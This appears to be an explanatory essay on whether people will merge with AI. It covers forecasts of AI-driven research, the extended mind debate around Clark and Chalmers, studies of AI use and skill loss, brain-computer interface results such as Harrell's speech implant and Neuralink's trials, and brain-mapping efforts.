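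Even forecasters who expected faster progress have underestimated it. Lifland and colleagues, who work at the AI Futures Project, made a new forecast less than three months before METR's assessment. Their most aggressive version put the chance that progress would by now be 1.7 times as fast at less than 4 per cent. They have since moved their prediction for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027. The size of their model's underestimate is a reason to update it, but also a reason not to rely too heavily on its next forecast.

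Of McDermott's objections, the charge of circularity looks the weakest now. He and Kurzweil both assumed that machines would have to reach human level before they could do the clever work. Instead, machines that outdo most mathematicians but can't design a useful test have begun to speed up research, with people filling the gaps. The events of 2026 don't bear on whether a perfect copy of a person would have mental states. A year of faster progress also doesn't establish a principle that would sustain it "without limit", and METR itself reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

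### People in the loop

For now, the self-improving system is a mixture of people and machines. Cotra compares the people in it to researchers in a time warp, who live through ten days for each day outside. This is a strong form of Vinge's intelligence amplification, and it concerns the boundary of thinking. If the researchers and their models kept working together as the models improved, they might jointly become superhuman without anyone having surgery.

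But the researchers are there because the machines can't yet do the work alone. Lifland and colleagues define a superhuman AI researcher, roughly, as one so capable that a company would rather fire all its human researchers and keep the AIs than have the world's best human team without AI. By that definition, the partnership ends when self-improvement succeeds. In Goertzel's chain, too, people are needed to build M1 but have no role afterwards.

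A merger could come from a different chain, in which M1 improves a person, who then helps to improve M1. But each of those steps would need its own slow safety trial, while a purely artificial M2 could be ready in months. Companies in a hurry will take the quicker chain unless somebody stops them. A machine far along that chain might well know how to connect itself to a human brain, so self-improving AI does make merger more feasible. It also removes the main practical reason to merge, because by then the machine would gain little from being connected to a human. On the evidence so far, self-improvement is more likely to make AI separate and stronger first, and people might later ask it for a merger.

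## Have people already merged with their tools?

Some writers think people and their tools have never been fully separate, so merging with technology doesn't require an implant or a superintelligence. One historian argued that humans and machines are the same kind of thing. Two philosophers argued that a notebook can be part of its owner's mind, and a feminist theorist thought the line between humans and machines had done enough harm that people should give it up. If any of them is right, Goertzel's claim may be true without a singularity, but it might then apply to anyone who uses a tool as simple as a diary.

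### The fourth discontinuity

Freud listed three blows to human vanity. Copernicus moved the Earth from the centre of the universe, Darwin placed humans among the animals, and Freud believed he had shown that people are not masters of their own minds. Bruce Mazlish, a historian at MIT, took up the list in a 1967 article and a 1993 book, both called *The Fourth Discontinuity*. He argued that each man had closed an imaginary gap between humans and the rest of nature, and that the gap between humans and machines would close next. According to a 1993 Publishers Weekly review of the book, Mazlish held that people differ from machines only in degree.

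Mazlish's three closed gaps do not show that a fourth will close, especially since he chose them because they had closed. Naturalists once saw no firm gap between dead matter and living animals, and thought rotting meat turned into maggots, until experiments showed that the maggots came from eggs. Mazlish's three cases also have little in common. Copernicus's discovery was about where people live, Darwin's was about their ancestors, and Freud's theory was about how much of their own minds they know.

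Engineering gives Mazlish better support than history does. In *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, Hong (2004) describes how Norbert Wiener's cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, explained both a person's deliberate movement and a torpedo's pursuit of a ship as motion corrected by feedback. Hong also found that, as computers began to do intellectual work, writers began to locate the essence of humanity in emotions rather than intelligence. Now that AI proves famous theorems, it is much easier than it was in 1967 to believe that human and machine intelligence differ only in degree.

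But things can be of the same kind without being joined. Humans and horses share ancestors, but a rider is not part of her horse. Kirkus Reviews, in its review of *The Fourth Discontinuity*, accepted that people and machines had shaped each other's development, but thought the idea that they share an essential nature would probably "remain a metaphor".

Mazlish did expect people to become so mechanical in body and mind that something like a new species, *Homo comboticus*, would replace them. However, he thought that computerised robots might also become a new species, living in symbiosis with the human one. Explaining the Future, a website that summarises the book, presents it as evidence of a convergence between people and technology. That reading seems odd, because two species living in symbiosis would still be separate, like Licklider's fig tree and wasp.

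### Otto and Inga

In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) made the more specific claim that some thinking already takes place outside the head. They began with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Imagining a shape turning takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Turning it on the screen takes about 300, including 200 to choose the button. The cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio had found that players often turn a shape to discover whether it will fit, so pressing the button helps them decide on a move as well as make it.

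A future player might have a brain implant that turns the shape as fast as the button does. Most people would probably count the implant's work as part of her thinking, but it does the same computation as the button and differs only in location. Clark and Chalmers concluded that location should not matter. By their reasoning, which philosophers call the parity principle, something outside the head is part of a person's thinking if it does a job that we would readily call thinking if it happened inside the head.

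Clark and Chalmers then extended the argument from thinking to belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and relies on a notebook for his memories, looks up the address in it and goes too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address, and Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed it before he opened the notebook. If an exact double of Otto had written down 51st Street by mistake, he would walk to 51st Street. Otto and his double have identical brains, so the difference in their beliefs must depend on their notebooks.

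An obvious reply is that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and learns the address when he reads it. In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark calls this the "Otto 2-step" and answers that we could just as well say Inga believes only that the address is in her memory. Nobody describes Inga that way, because she uses her memory without having beliefs about it, and Otto uses his notebook in the same way. This is a good answer for Otto, but it depends on his using the notebook so habitually that he hardly notices it, and most people do notice their notebooks.

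Clark and Chalmers identified four features that make Otto's case convincing:

1. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it might be relevant.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He accepts what he reads there automatically.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, which is why it is there.

Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether belief requires the fourth criterion, that the person consciously endorsed the information in the past, since a person might pick up beliefs without noticing. According to a footnote in "The Extended Mind", their names appear in order of how strongly they believed the main thesis, so Chalmers, listed second, was less convinced.

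### Does a phone qualify, or an AI assistant?

The conditions give different results for different uses of the same device.

| Condition | Addresses saved on a phone | Web search on a phone | AI assistant in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant use | Yes, for most owners | Often | Yes, for heavy users |
| Easy access | Yes | Yes, with a signal | Yes, with a signal |
| Automatic trust | Yes | No, for a careful user | No, for a careful user |
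| Accepted in the past | Yes, if the owner saved them | No | Only for what the user has told it |

Addresses saved on a phone meet the conditions for being part of the mind about as well as Otto's notebook does. *Enacting Media* gives an iPhone as an example of a device that could count as part of the mind if it is reliable, trustworthy and accessible. A flat battery doesn't disqualify it, since Inga keeps her beliefs while she is asleep. But Clark and Chalmers expected the internet to fail several of the conditions for most people, and Clark later wrote that Google on a phone would fail the condition of trust. The addresses saved on a phone can therefore be part of its owner's mind even though the web she searches with it is not.

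AI assistants sometimes make up facts, so a sensible user checks what they say, as she would with a colleague who might be wrong. A user who believes whatever the assistant tells him comes much closer to meeting the theory's conditions for merging. The theory therefore implies that the people who have merged most fully with AI are the most gullible. This is an unattractive result, but it does not refute the theory, because people also trust their own inaccurate memories.

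The fourth condition causes more trouble. Otto's notebook held the address before he looked, but an assistant composes its answer when asked and may give a different one tomorrow, so it is hard to say what the user believed beforehand. Dropping the condition creates a worse problem, because someone who fully trusted her assistant would then already believe everything it could correctly tell her, including the melting points of compounds she has never heard of. Philosophers call this problem "cognitive bloat".

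The Tetris example fits an AI assistant better, because it requires only that the assistant take part in a person's thinking while she uses it. Suppose an engineer spends an afternoon working out a design with an AI, each building on the other's suggestions. If the AI's share of the reasoning had happened in her head, everyone would call it thinking, so the parity principle seems to apply. But it would apply equally to a human colleague's share, so the principle can show that thinking is going on outside the engineer's head without showing that the thinking is hers.

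### The pencil objection

*Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, by Adams and Aizawa, two of the theory's main critics, opens with a joke: "Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4?" They have Clark answer that it was coupled to a mathematician. They accuse him of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which is inferring that one thing is part of another because the two interact closely. The neurons that control a muscle, for example, interact closely with it but are not part of it.

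Piredda replies in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* (2017) that the neurons and the muscle are both parts of one neuromuscular system. She thinks defenders of the extended mind should admit that they make the inference but deny that it is a fallacy, because close interaction is the best available guide to a system's boundaries. Clark's answer, quoted in *Notes on Clark's Review 4* (2010), is that coupling mainly determines which system a process belongs to. The two halves of a brain count as one system because so many signals pass between them. Aizawa responds there that a monitor belongs to a computer but does not compute. By the same reasoning, the notebook could belong to Otto's cognitive system without doing any thinking.

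That reply works against notebooks, so the argument depends heavily on what counts as thinking. Adams and Aizawa propose that thinking must involve "non-derived" content, which doesn't depend on anyone's agreement. The word "dog" refers to dogs because English speakers use it that way, but a thought about a dog needs no such convention. Clark objects that people can reason by picturing the overlapping circles of a Venn diagram, although the meaning of the overlap is a convention. He adds that a thinking process could contain some conventional symbols as long as they connect with thoughts that have their own content, and Otto's brain supplies such thoughts. Adams and Aizawa dispute the Venn diagram example, but they do not require every part of a thinking process to have non-derived content, so the notebook could still be part of one.

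They also argued that brains process information differently from devices, pointing out that only brains could then use language, recognise faces in varying conditions and drive cars. AI now does all three. Their view of content has also become less of an obstacle. They reasoned that nobody can give neurons a meaning by agreement, because nobody knows which neurons to choose. Much the same is true of the artificial neural networks behind today's AI. Engineers do not assign meanings to most of the numbers inside them, and researchers have to investigate afterwards what those numbers represent.

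An AI assistant is therefore a much better candidate for a thinking thing than a pencil is, but this supports the extended mind thesis less than one might expect. Unlike a pencil, an AI can do an engineer's design work while she is away, and the more it can do without her, the weaker the case for calling its thinking hers.

The philosopher Michael Wheeler distinguishes "extended" thinking, in which a tool is part of what does the thinking, from "embedded" thinking, in which the tool only helps the thinker. When someone turns jigsaw pieces to see where they fit, the pieces are part of what does the thinking on the extended view and aids to it on the embedded view. Both views predict that she will solve the puzzle faster if she can handle the pieces, so watching her cannot show which view is right.

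The comparison also depends on its level of detail. People remember the first and last items on a list best, and notebooks have no such quirk. Wheeler notes that if these quirks matter, Otto's notebook fails the parity test. Piredda answers that an animal whose memory worked differently from ours would still have a memory. Later versions of the theory put less weight on parity and more on how tools complement the brain, since a notebook is useful because it doesn't forget as people do. That describes work with AI well, but it doesn't show that people and AI have merged, since Licklider's fig tree and wasp also complement each other and are still separate organisms.

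### Clark on generative AI

In *What Generative AI Reveals About the Human Mind* (2024), Clark compared generative AI systems with human brains, which he thinks also work largely by prediction. Like Mazlish, he was describing a similarity of kind. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he argued that humans have always built hybrid thinking systems out of brains and tools, so working with AI continues an old habit. One of his examples is Go, in which human players began to make more original moves after programs had beaten the champions.

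The Go players are an encouraging example, but they seem to have learned from the machines as a student learns from a teacher. They play their matches without a computer, so whatever they gained is in their own heads. Clark also wants people to get better at judging when to trust an AI. The advice is sensible but hard to reconcile with his earlier condition of automatic trust, because a user who follows it will treat the AI less like a memory and more like an adviser.

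Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, reversed the usual question and asked whether an AI could have an extended mind. They built a chatbot called Digital Andy from 58 of Clark's publications, almost a million words. A program split the text into 7,931 paragraphs and turned each into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. When a user asks a question, the program converts it in the same way, finds the 20 closest paragraphs and gives them to a language model with the question, so the paragraphs serve as the model's external memory.

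They concluded that Digital Andy was not an extended system. Otto decides to open his notebook, whereas the language model only receives what another program has looked up. Many AI agents in 2026 decide for themselves when to search. If such an agent qualified as an extended system, its extended mind would not include a human.

A human could also be the accessory. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes Clark's view that "Cognition is organism centered even when it is not organism bound", meaning that the brain remains the most active part of the system. The paper challenges this view and proposes "human-extended machine cognition", in which a machine is at the centre and people supply some of its processing. An AI agent that works all day on a program and stops twice to ask its user what she prefers fits that description fairly well. She and the agent may form one system, but she is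 closer to being the accessory than the agent is.

In some cases between these extremes, it is hard to say who had the idea. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coined "midtended" for processes between the intended and the extended. Suppose a woman begins a letter of condolence, an AI suggests the next sentence, and she keeps it because it seems right. The AI has supplied part of what she came to mean, whereas Otto's notebook contains only what he wrote in it.

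### Memory, skill and authorship

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT asked 54 people to write short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. Some ChatGPT users claimed full authorship of their essays, some denied it, and others claimed a share. The groups were small, and only 18 people returned for a fourth session, in which they changed methods. Failing to quote a sentence that a machine wrote is weak evidence of damage to memory, since the person may never have learned it.

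Larger experiments have measured how using AI affects skill. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, studied nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 scored 48 per cent higher on the practice problems than pupils without one, but 17 per cent lower on a later exam taken without the chatbot. A version that gave teacher-designed hints raised practice scores even more and largely avoided the loss. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without one, although users who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who just had it write the code. The quiz came straight after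 a short task, so it can't show what happens over months of use.

Experienced people may lose skills too. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In 1,443 examinations done without AI, the share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 per cent before AI was introduced to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The doctors may have come to rely on the AI, but this was not a randomised trial, and the patients or the workload may also have changed.

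Clark and Chalmers expected something like this, since they wrote that removing the external part of a coupled system lowers its performance just as removing part of the brain would. A defender of their view could therefore say that the Polish doctors had lost part of their minds whenever the AI was off. The figures are consistent with that, but also with the embedded view's simpler explanation that the doctors were out of practice.

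Nyholm (2023) also considers the possibility that AI lets people behave in artificially intelligent ways without extending their minds. This seems to fit the Turkish pupils best. Their practice scores rose while the chatbot did some of the work, but their exam scores suggest that they gained little of its ability. The essay writers' doubts about authorship also fit this possibility, because people rarely wonder whether their own memory deserves part of the credit. All these experiments used older or narrower systems than the assistants of late 2026, which do more of the work and so give people less practice unless someone designs them otherwise.

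### Haraway and the owners of the machines

Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline coined the word "cyborg", short for "cybernetic organism", in 1960 while thinking about how people might live in space. In her 1985 essay *A Manifesto for Cyborgs*, Donna Haraway applied it to everyone. She argued that late twentieth-century science had blurred the lines between humans and animals, organisms and machines, and the physical and the non-physical.

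She welcomed this for political reasons. She thought that divisions such as human and animal, man and woman, or nature and culture had long helped some groups to dominate others, and she distrusted feminists who appealed to a natural womanhood. Her ironic alternative was the cyborg, which has no pure origin to return to. She called the essay an argument for "pleasure in the confusion of boundaries and for responsibility in their construction". She was recommending a way of thinking about people, so no measurement of memory or brain activity could refute it. Her argument also doesn't predict that anyone will become superintelligent, and the harm done by a distinction doesn't show that the distinction is false.

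Somebody builds and controls the tools that people think with. Otto owns his notebook, and nobody else can rewrite it remotely. Autonomy's *The ethics of extension* points out that technology companies keep a lot of control over people's phones, including what information they extract and how users navigate. If a phone is part of its owner's mind, a company can change that mind with a software update.

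Clark and Chalmers wondered whether Otto would believe a false entry slipped into his notebook. New Scientist links to a 2019 experiment that comes close to testing this. Researchers secretly added a word to lists that people had typed and saved, and people often failed to notice and accepted the word as their own. This fits Clark and Chalmers's condition that people automatically trust what is stored in an extended memory. They also concluded that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person.

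### How far the argument reaches

Goertzel has remarked that people already operate as hybrids, and *Instrumental succession* goes further, calling the merger of humans and AI "a present reality". It argues that language models consist of patterns drawn from human thought and that they reason in human concepts. Language models do originate in human thought, but this makes them humanity's descendants, as in Moravec's picture, and does not merge them with anyone.

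The extended mind thesis gives "hybrid" a more exact meaning, which concerns how people think. People do some of their remembering and reasoning with things outside their heads, and it is reasonable to call a few well-trusted tools part of that process, even if they never enter the body.

Clark and Chalmers also thought that the self extends, so that Otto is a system made up of a man and a notebook. This claim about what Otto consists of while he is alive gives no reason to think he could survive as the notebook if the man died. Uploading would require that kind of survival, with a computer in place of the notebook.

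The argument does even less to remove the boundary in society. Clark and Chalmers allowed that in a very interdependent couple, one partner's memory might hold some of the other's beliefs. A wife who remembers all her husband's appointments might then be part of his mind, but they would still be two people, and either could leave the marriage.

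## How close are scientists to connecting brains to computers, or copying them?

Engineers are much further along in connecting brains to computers than in copying them. Dozens of paralysed people have implants that let them type, speak or move a cursor. These implants join a person to a computer far more literally than a notebook joins Otto to his memories. Kurzweil expects links to the neocortex in the 2030s. Uploading would require a working copy of a whole brain, and nobody has yet made a faithful one for any animal, even a worm.

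### How an implant turns firing into words

When a neuron fires, the voltage around it changes for about a thousandth of a second, and a nearby metal electrode can pick up the change. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes an implant that uses 256 such electrodes to restore speech. The participant has ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026) identifies him as Casey Harrell. In 2023, when he was 45, surgeons put four small electrode arrays into the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. He could no longer speak clearly, but that area was still active whenever he tried.

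The system turns this activity into words in four steps:

1. Amplifiers sample the voltage at each electrode 30,000 times a second.
2. A program counts the sharp voltage drops that mark nearby firing and measures the strength of the signal. This gives two numbers per electrode, or 512 in all, every 20 milliseconds.
3. A neural network uses these numbers to estimate, every 80 milliseconds, which of 39 English speech sounds Harrell is trying to make.
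4. Language models find the likeliest sequence of words from a vocabulary of 125,000. A synthetic version of his old voice can then read the sentence aloud.

The network learned from sentences with known wording, and it keeps adjusting in the background as the signals drift. To move a cursor, Harrell imagines moving his right hand, and a second network turns the activity at the same electrodes into the cursor's speed and direction.

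Some of the accuracy of a decoded sentence comes from what the language model has learned about English. In *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity*, Khanday (2026) trained a decoder on recordings from a person with ALS and left out the language model. It got 23.8 per cent of characters wrong. If those errors fell at random, only about a quarter of five-letter words would be correct (0.762^5 ≈ 0.26). In practice many of the errors were misplaced breaks between words, but the text would still be hard to read.

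### Speech and cursor control

Harrell has the best record of everyday use. In less than two years he ran the system for more than 3,800 hours, while keeping a full-time job, and produced 183,060 sentences, or almost two million words. He averaged 56 words a minute, compared with 6.3 using a head-controlled mouse and 6.8 through a trained interpreter. At 56 words a minute, that output would take about 580 hours, so he was speaking for roughly 15 per cent of the time the system was on.

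He rated 53 per cent of the sentences as right first time and 26 per cent as mostly right, and he corrected another 13 per cent. The remaining 8 per cent or so were wrong. In tests where he repeated sentences from a screen, word accuracy was above 99 per cent when he tried to speak aloud, but he managed only 31 words a minute. When he mouthed the words silently, he reached 50 words a minute with 96.5 per cent accuracy. Quoting the 99 per cent accuracy alongside the speed of 50 words a minute would be misleading, because they came from different ways of speaking.

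Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, published a faster result in October 2026. One person with ALS reached 75 words a minute in the first week, with 5.8 per cent of words wrong. The Chinese article *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* ("Musk, who got ALS patients speaking, is not yet in first place"; 江流川, 2026) points out that the company has released no full paper. Neuralink has not disclosed whether 75 was the average or the peak, or whether the participant knew the sentences in advance.

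Vocabulary matters as much as speed when judging brain-computer interfaces for communication. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) reviews a system that starts producing a voice about a second after the user silently begins trying to speak. It reached 90.9 words a minute when the user chose among 50 set phrases and 47.5 with a vocabulary of 1,024 words, though the sentences in the second test had each appeared about seven times in the training data. Typing through a brain-computer interface is slower but flexible. Mass General Brigham's *brain computer interface enables rapid communication for paralyzed people* describes two participants who typed by attempting finger movements on an imagined keyboard. The faster one reached 22 words a minute. The table adds two results from 2023, which *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer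 interfaces* also reviews.

| System | People | Words a minute | Words wrong | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink, 2026, first week | 1 | 75 | 5.8% | 125,000 |
| Harrell, repeating sentences aloud | 1 | 31 | Under 1% | 125,000 |
| Harrell, repeating sentences silently | 1 | 50 | 3.5% | 125,000 |
| Harrell, his own sentences at home | 1 | 56 | Rated by sentence only | 125,000 |
| Typing with attempted finger movements | 2 | Up to 22 | 1.6% | Spelled by letter |
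| University of California, San Francisco, 2023 | 1 | 78 | 25% | 1,024 |
| Stanford, 2023 | 1 | 62 | 23.8% | 125,000 |

Speed has hardly risen since 2023, but errors have fallen by three-quarters or more, a large gain for someone who wants to be understood. However, almost every row describes one person. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026) chose not to pool such scores in their survey of the field, *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, because the tasks and test conditions differ so much.

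Researchers measure cursor control in bits per second. Picking one square from a 14-by-14 grid conveys log2(196), or about 7.6 bits. With his brain implant, Harrell averaged 2.9 bits per second on that grid, or one correct choice every 2.6 seconds. An eye tracker, which needs no surgery, gave him only 0.8. On a coarser grid of 36 large squares, he did better with the eye tracker, at 2.59 bits per second compared with 1.67 for the implant. That result favours the external instruments that Bernal rejected.

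Neuralink's cursor is much faster. According to the Russian news report *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей* (Jin, 2026), the company announced a record of 11.32 bits per second in October and said this was faster than most able-bodied people. Neuralink had also trained a model on recordings from more than 50,000 hours of use by its participants, which cut recalibration for some of them from ten minutes a day to ten minutes a week.

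### The companies

By January 2026, 21 people had Neuralink's implant, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), which relays the company's own figures. UCLH BRC's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial* reports seven participants in Britain. PRIME, the company's first trial, planned for 15 participants and accepts no healthy volunteers, according to the trial record reproduced in Veeva's *precise robotically implanted brain computer interface*. Veeva's *VOICE* gives a target of six for the speech trial, which began in October 2025 and should end in October 2028. The legal deadline for reporting its results is a year later, according to FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT07224256*. Both trials are feasibility studies, an early stage of research that checks for safety problems and signs that a device works before a larger trial.

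Researchers still have to show, among other things, that implants last. Many of the fine threads in Neuralink's first participant pulled out of his brain within weeks of the surgery in 2024, and engineers had to rewrite the decoder to recover his cursor speed. Harrell's stiffer electrodes have lasted better, and more than 90 per cent of those in each array still detected neurons firing after 19 months. But they connect through his skin to a cart of computers, and a carer spends about 20 minutes a day setting up the system. *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces* describes the longest home use on record, about seven years, by a woman with late-stage ALS who could use her implant only to make clicks.

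Paradromics, a Texas company, is at an earlier stage. Paradromics (2026) announced in September that its first participant had used the implant to answer open-ended questions and talk to her grandchildren by phone. Synchron avoids opening the skull by threading a mesh of electrodes through a vein until it lies beside the motor cortex. Ten people received it in the company's first two trials, four in Australia and six in the United States. Electrodes inside a blood vessel pick up only the combined activity of many neurons, so users mostly make simple selections.

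Merge Labs and Subsense want to avoid implanting electrodes in brain tissue. Merge, which Sam Altman co-founded, plans to use ultrasound and engineered molecules. Subsense, which Kurzweil advises, plans to deliver nanoparticles through the nose. Subsense's design is the most similar of all these designs to the tiny devices in Kurzweil's books, and among the least tested. Both companies were still doing laboratory research when they described these plans.

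### Putting signals in

Harrell's implant only reads signals from the brain. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* calls current speech implants "one-directional" because they send no signals back. A merger of the kind Kurzweil describes would need signals to travel both ways, and the evidence for that comes mainly from research on the senses.

Restoring hearing is the oldest success in connecting brains to computers. More than a million people have received cochlear implants, which use around 20 electrodes to stimulate a nerve of some 30,000 fibres. Most users can follow speech in a quiet room, though music often sounds poor. The brain can evidently make good use of a crude signal if it arrives through a nerve that already carries sound.

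For touch, surgeons place electrodes in the brain itself. *A brain-computer interface that evokes tactile sensations improves robotic arm control* (Flesher and colleagues, 2021) describes a paralysed man who moved a robotic arm by thought. When sensors in the robot's fingers triggered small currents in the touch area of his cortex, he felt pressure in his own hand. With this feedback, his median time to pick up and move an object fell from 20.9 seconds to 10.2, compared with the second or two an able-bodied person needs.

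The best recent result in restoring sight came from an implant in the eye rather than the brain. Holz and colleagues (2025) put a two-millimetre chip with 378 light-sensitive pixels under the retinas of 38 people who had lost their central vision. After a year, 26 of the 32 who returned for testing could read noticeably smaller letters than before. Implants in the visual cortex could in principle help people whose eyes or optic nerves no longer work, but so far the few volunteers have seen only patterns of dots and simple shapes. *Elon Musk says Neuralink's brain implants could help people with paralysis* (Priyadarshini, 2026) describes Blindsight, Neuralink's implant for blind people, as one of Musk's ambitions.

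Sensations are easier to produce with brain stimulation than thoughts are, because the brain lays out the senses in maps. Neighbouring points on the skin activate neighbouring patches of cortex, so a surgeon knows roughly where to stimulate to produce a feeling in the index finger. Nobody knows which neurons to stimulate to teach someone that Lima is the capital of Peru, and the right set probably differs from one person to the next.

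The nearest anyone has come is to strengthen a memory while a person is forming it. Hampson and colleagues (2018) recorded from the hippocampus, a region essential to memory, in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes there for medical reasons. They identified the firing patterns that accompanied successful remembering, then stimulated the same cells in those patterns. Short-term memory for pictures improved by about 37 per cent. The group was small, and because epilepsy often impairs memory, this could be another case of repair. The electrodes supplied no information of their own, so the patients still had to see the pictures first. Yang and colleagues end their survey with what they describe as a prospective five-level path from simple commands to "bidirectional cognitive exchange".

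### Ten bits a second

People speak at about 150 words a minute, which is 15 characters a second at six characters a word, counting the space. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, so speech runs at roughly 15 bits per second. Claude Shannon asked people to guess the next letter of a text and estimated 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character, which would put speech at 9 to 20 bits per second. At one bit per character, Harrell's 56 words a minute are 5.6 bits per second and Neuralink's 75 are 7.5.

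In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) made similar estimates for many activities and kept getting about 10 bits per second. A good typist types 120 words a minute, which is 10 bits per second if a word has five characters and each character carries about one bit. A champion who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded first studies it for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has 4.3 × 10^19 possible arrangements, or 65 bits, so he takes in about 12 bits per second. The senses gather roughly a billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister concluded that Musk could connect to a computer just as well by telephone as through a brain implant.

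Paradromics, which sells implants designed to carry a lot of data, objects in *The Case for High-Data-Rate BCIs* that the argument assumes 10 bits per second captures everything a person does. The company has an obvious interest, but other scientists have made the same point. In *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski (2025) argue that Zheng and Meister count only deliberate choices. Somebody carrying a full cup of coffee across a rocky beach constantly adjusts dozens of muscles, and an estimate based on typing includes none of those adjustments.

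This objection seems right about the brain as a whole, and it matters for anyone building a prosthetic body. It gives less support to the hope of communicating faster, because what a person wants to tell a computer consists mostly of deliberate choices. A device can also have more capacity than its user can fill. Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports more than 200 bits per second for the company's implant, but that is a hardware benchmark, and no person has expressed anything at that speed.

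Musk predicts far higher speeds in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, recorded in 2024: 100 bits per second, then a thousand, and "maybe" a megabit in five years. Reaching a million bits per second by the summer of 2029, from 11.32 in October 2026, would take 16 doublings, or one every two months. Neuralink's participants had passed 10 bits per second by January 2026, so the record rose by at most 13 per cent in the following nine months.

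### Repair and enhancement

These implants read the motor cortex, which sends commands to the muscles. Harrell's electrodes pick up roughly the commands that would have moved his lips and tongue before he became ill. He still has to think of a sentence and try to say it at his own pace, so a better decoder should bring him closer to ordinary speech, but nothing about the process suggests it would take him beyond that. A speech-implant researcher quoted in techyes' *Neuralink bcis bet* calls it a "false assumption" that decoders will outperform the natural body at typing or swinging a baseball bat.

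The benefit also depends on how fast a person can already communicate. Harrell went from fewer than 7 words a minute to 56, an eightfold gain that may well justify brain surgery. A healthy person who talks at 150 words a minute would lose almost two-thirds of her speed if she used the same implant instead.

Neuralink's cursor record is the most likely exception. Tesla North puts ordinary mouse use at 8 to 10 bits per second, and a signal taken straight from the cortex avoids the delay of moving an arm. But the company is comparing its fastest participant with typical mouse users, and a professional video-game player would be a fairer comparison. Even if the lead is real, clicking on squares slightly faster than a hand can is of little use to people who want to think better.

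Kurzweil expects computers to serve as extra layers of cortex, which is more ambitious than using a brain implant to move a cursor faster. The link between the brain's two halves suggests how much capacity this might take. It has about 200 million nerve fibres, whereas Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes. *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis* (Stevenson and Kording, 2011) found that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that rate, going from a thousand channels to 200 million would take more than 120 years. A new method could beat the trend, and a useful link might need far fewer channels than the brain's own, but both would have to be true for such a link to arrive in the 2030s.

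### Maps of the wiring

To copy a brain, scientists would first have to record how it is built. The usual method is to slice preserved tissue thinner than a wavelength of light, photograph every slice with an electron microscope, and trace each neuron from one image to the next. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.

| Tissue | Neurons | Synapses (connections) | Mapped? |
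|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 302 | About 7,000 | Yes, 1986 |
| Adult fruit fly brain | 139,255 | About 50 million | Yes, 2024 |
| A cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex | More than 200,000 cells, many of them not neurons | 523 million | Yes, 2025, though people have checked only a fraction of the tracing |
| Whole mouse brain | About 70 million | Unknown | No |
| Human brain | About 86 billion | Around 100 trillion | No |

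The human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's. Storage alone would be a problem. Shapson-Coe and colleagues (2024) imaged a cubic millimetre of human cortex, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data, or 1.4 million gigabytes. A whole brain is around 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so imaging it at the same resolution would produce about 1.7 billion terabytes.

A finished wiring map would be only part of what an emulation needs. Microscope images show which neurons touch, and the size of each contact gives a rough idea of its strength. But they don't show how readily each cell fires, how its connections change with learning, or which chemicals drift between cells that never touch.

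Scientists have had a wiring diagram of the 302 neurons in the worm *C. elegans* for forty years, and the diagram would fit easily on a phone. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi and colleagues (2023) used light to activate the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The signals often did not spread as the wiring predicted, partly because neurons also influence one another through chemicals released outside the synapses.

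### Running a copy

Research on flies has been more encouraging. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu and colleagues (2024) turned the fly's connectome into a computer simulation in which every neuron adds up its incoming signals and fires when the total crosses a threshold. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts, and most of the predictions they checked in living flies held up. So a wiring map can explain some reflexes without much detail about individual cells. However, the model doesn't learn, and its neurons are silent until stimulated, whereas a living fly's brain is always active.

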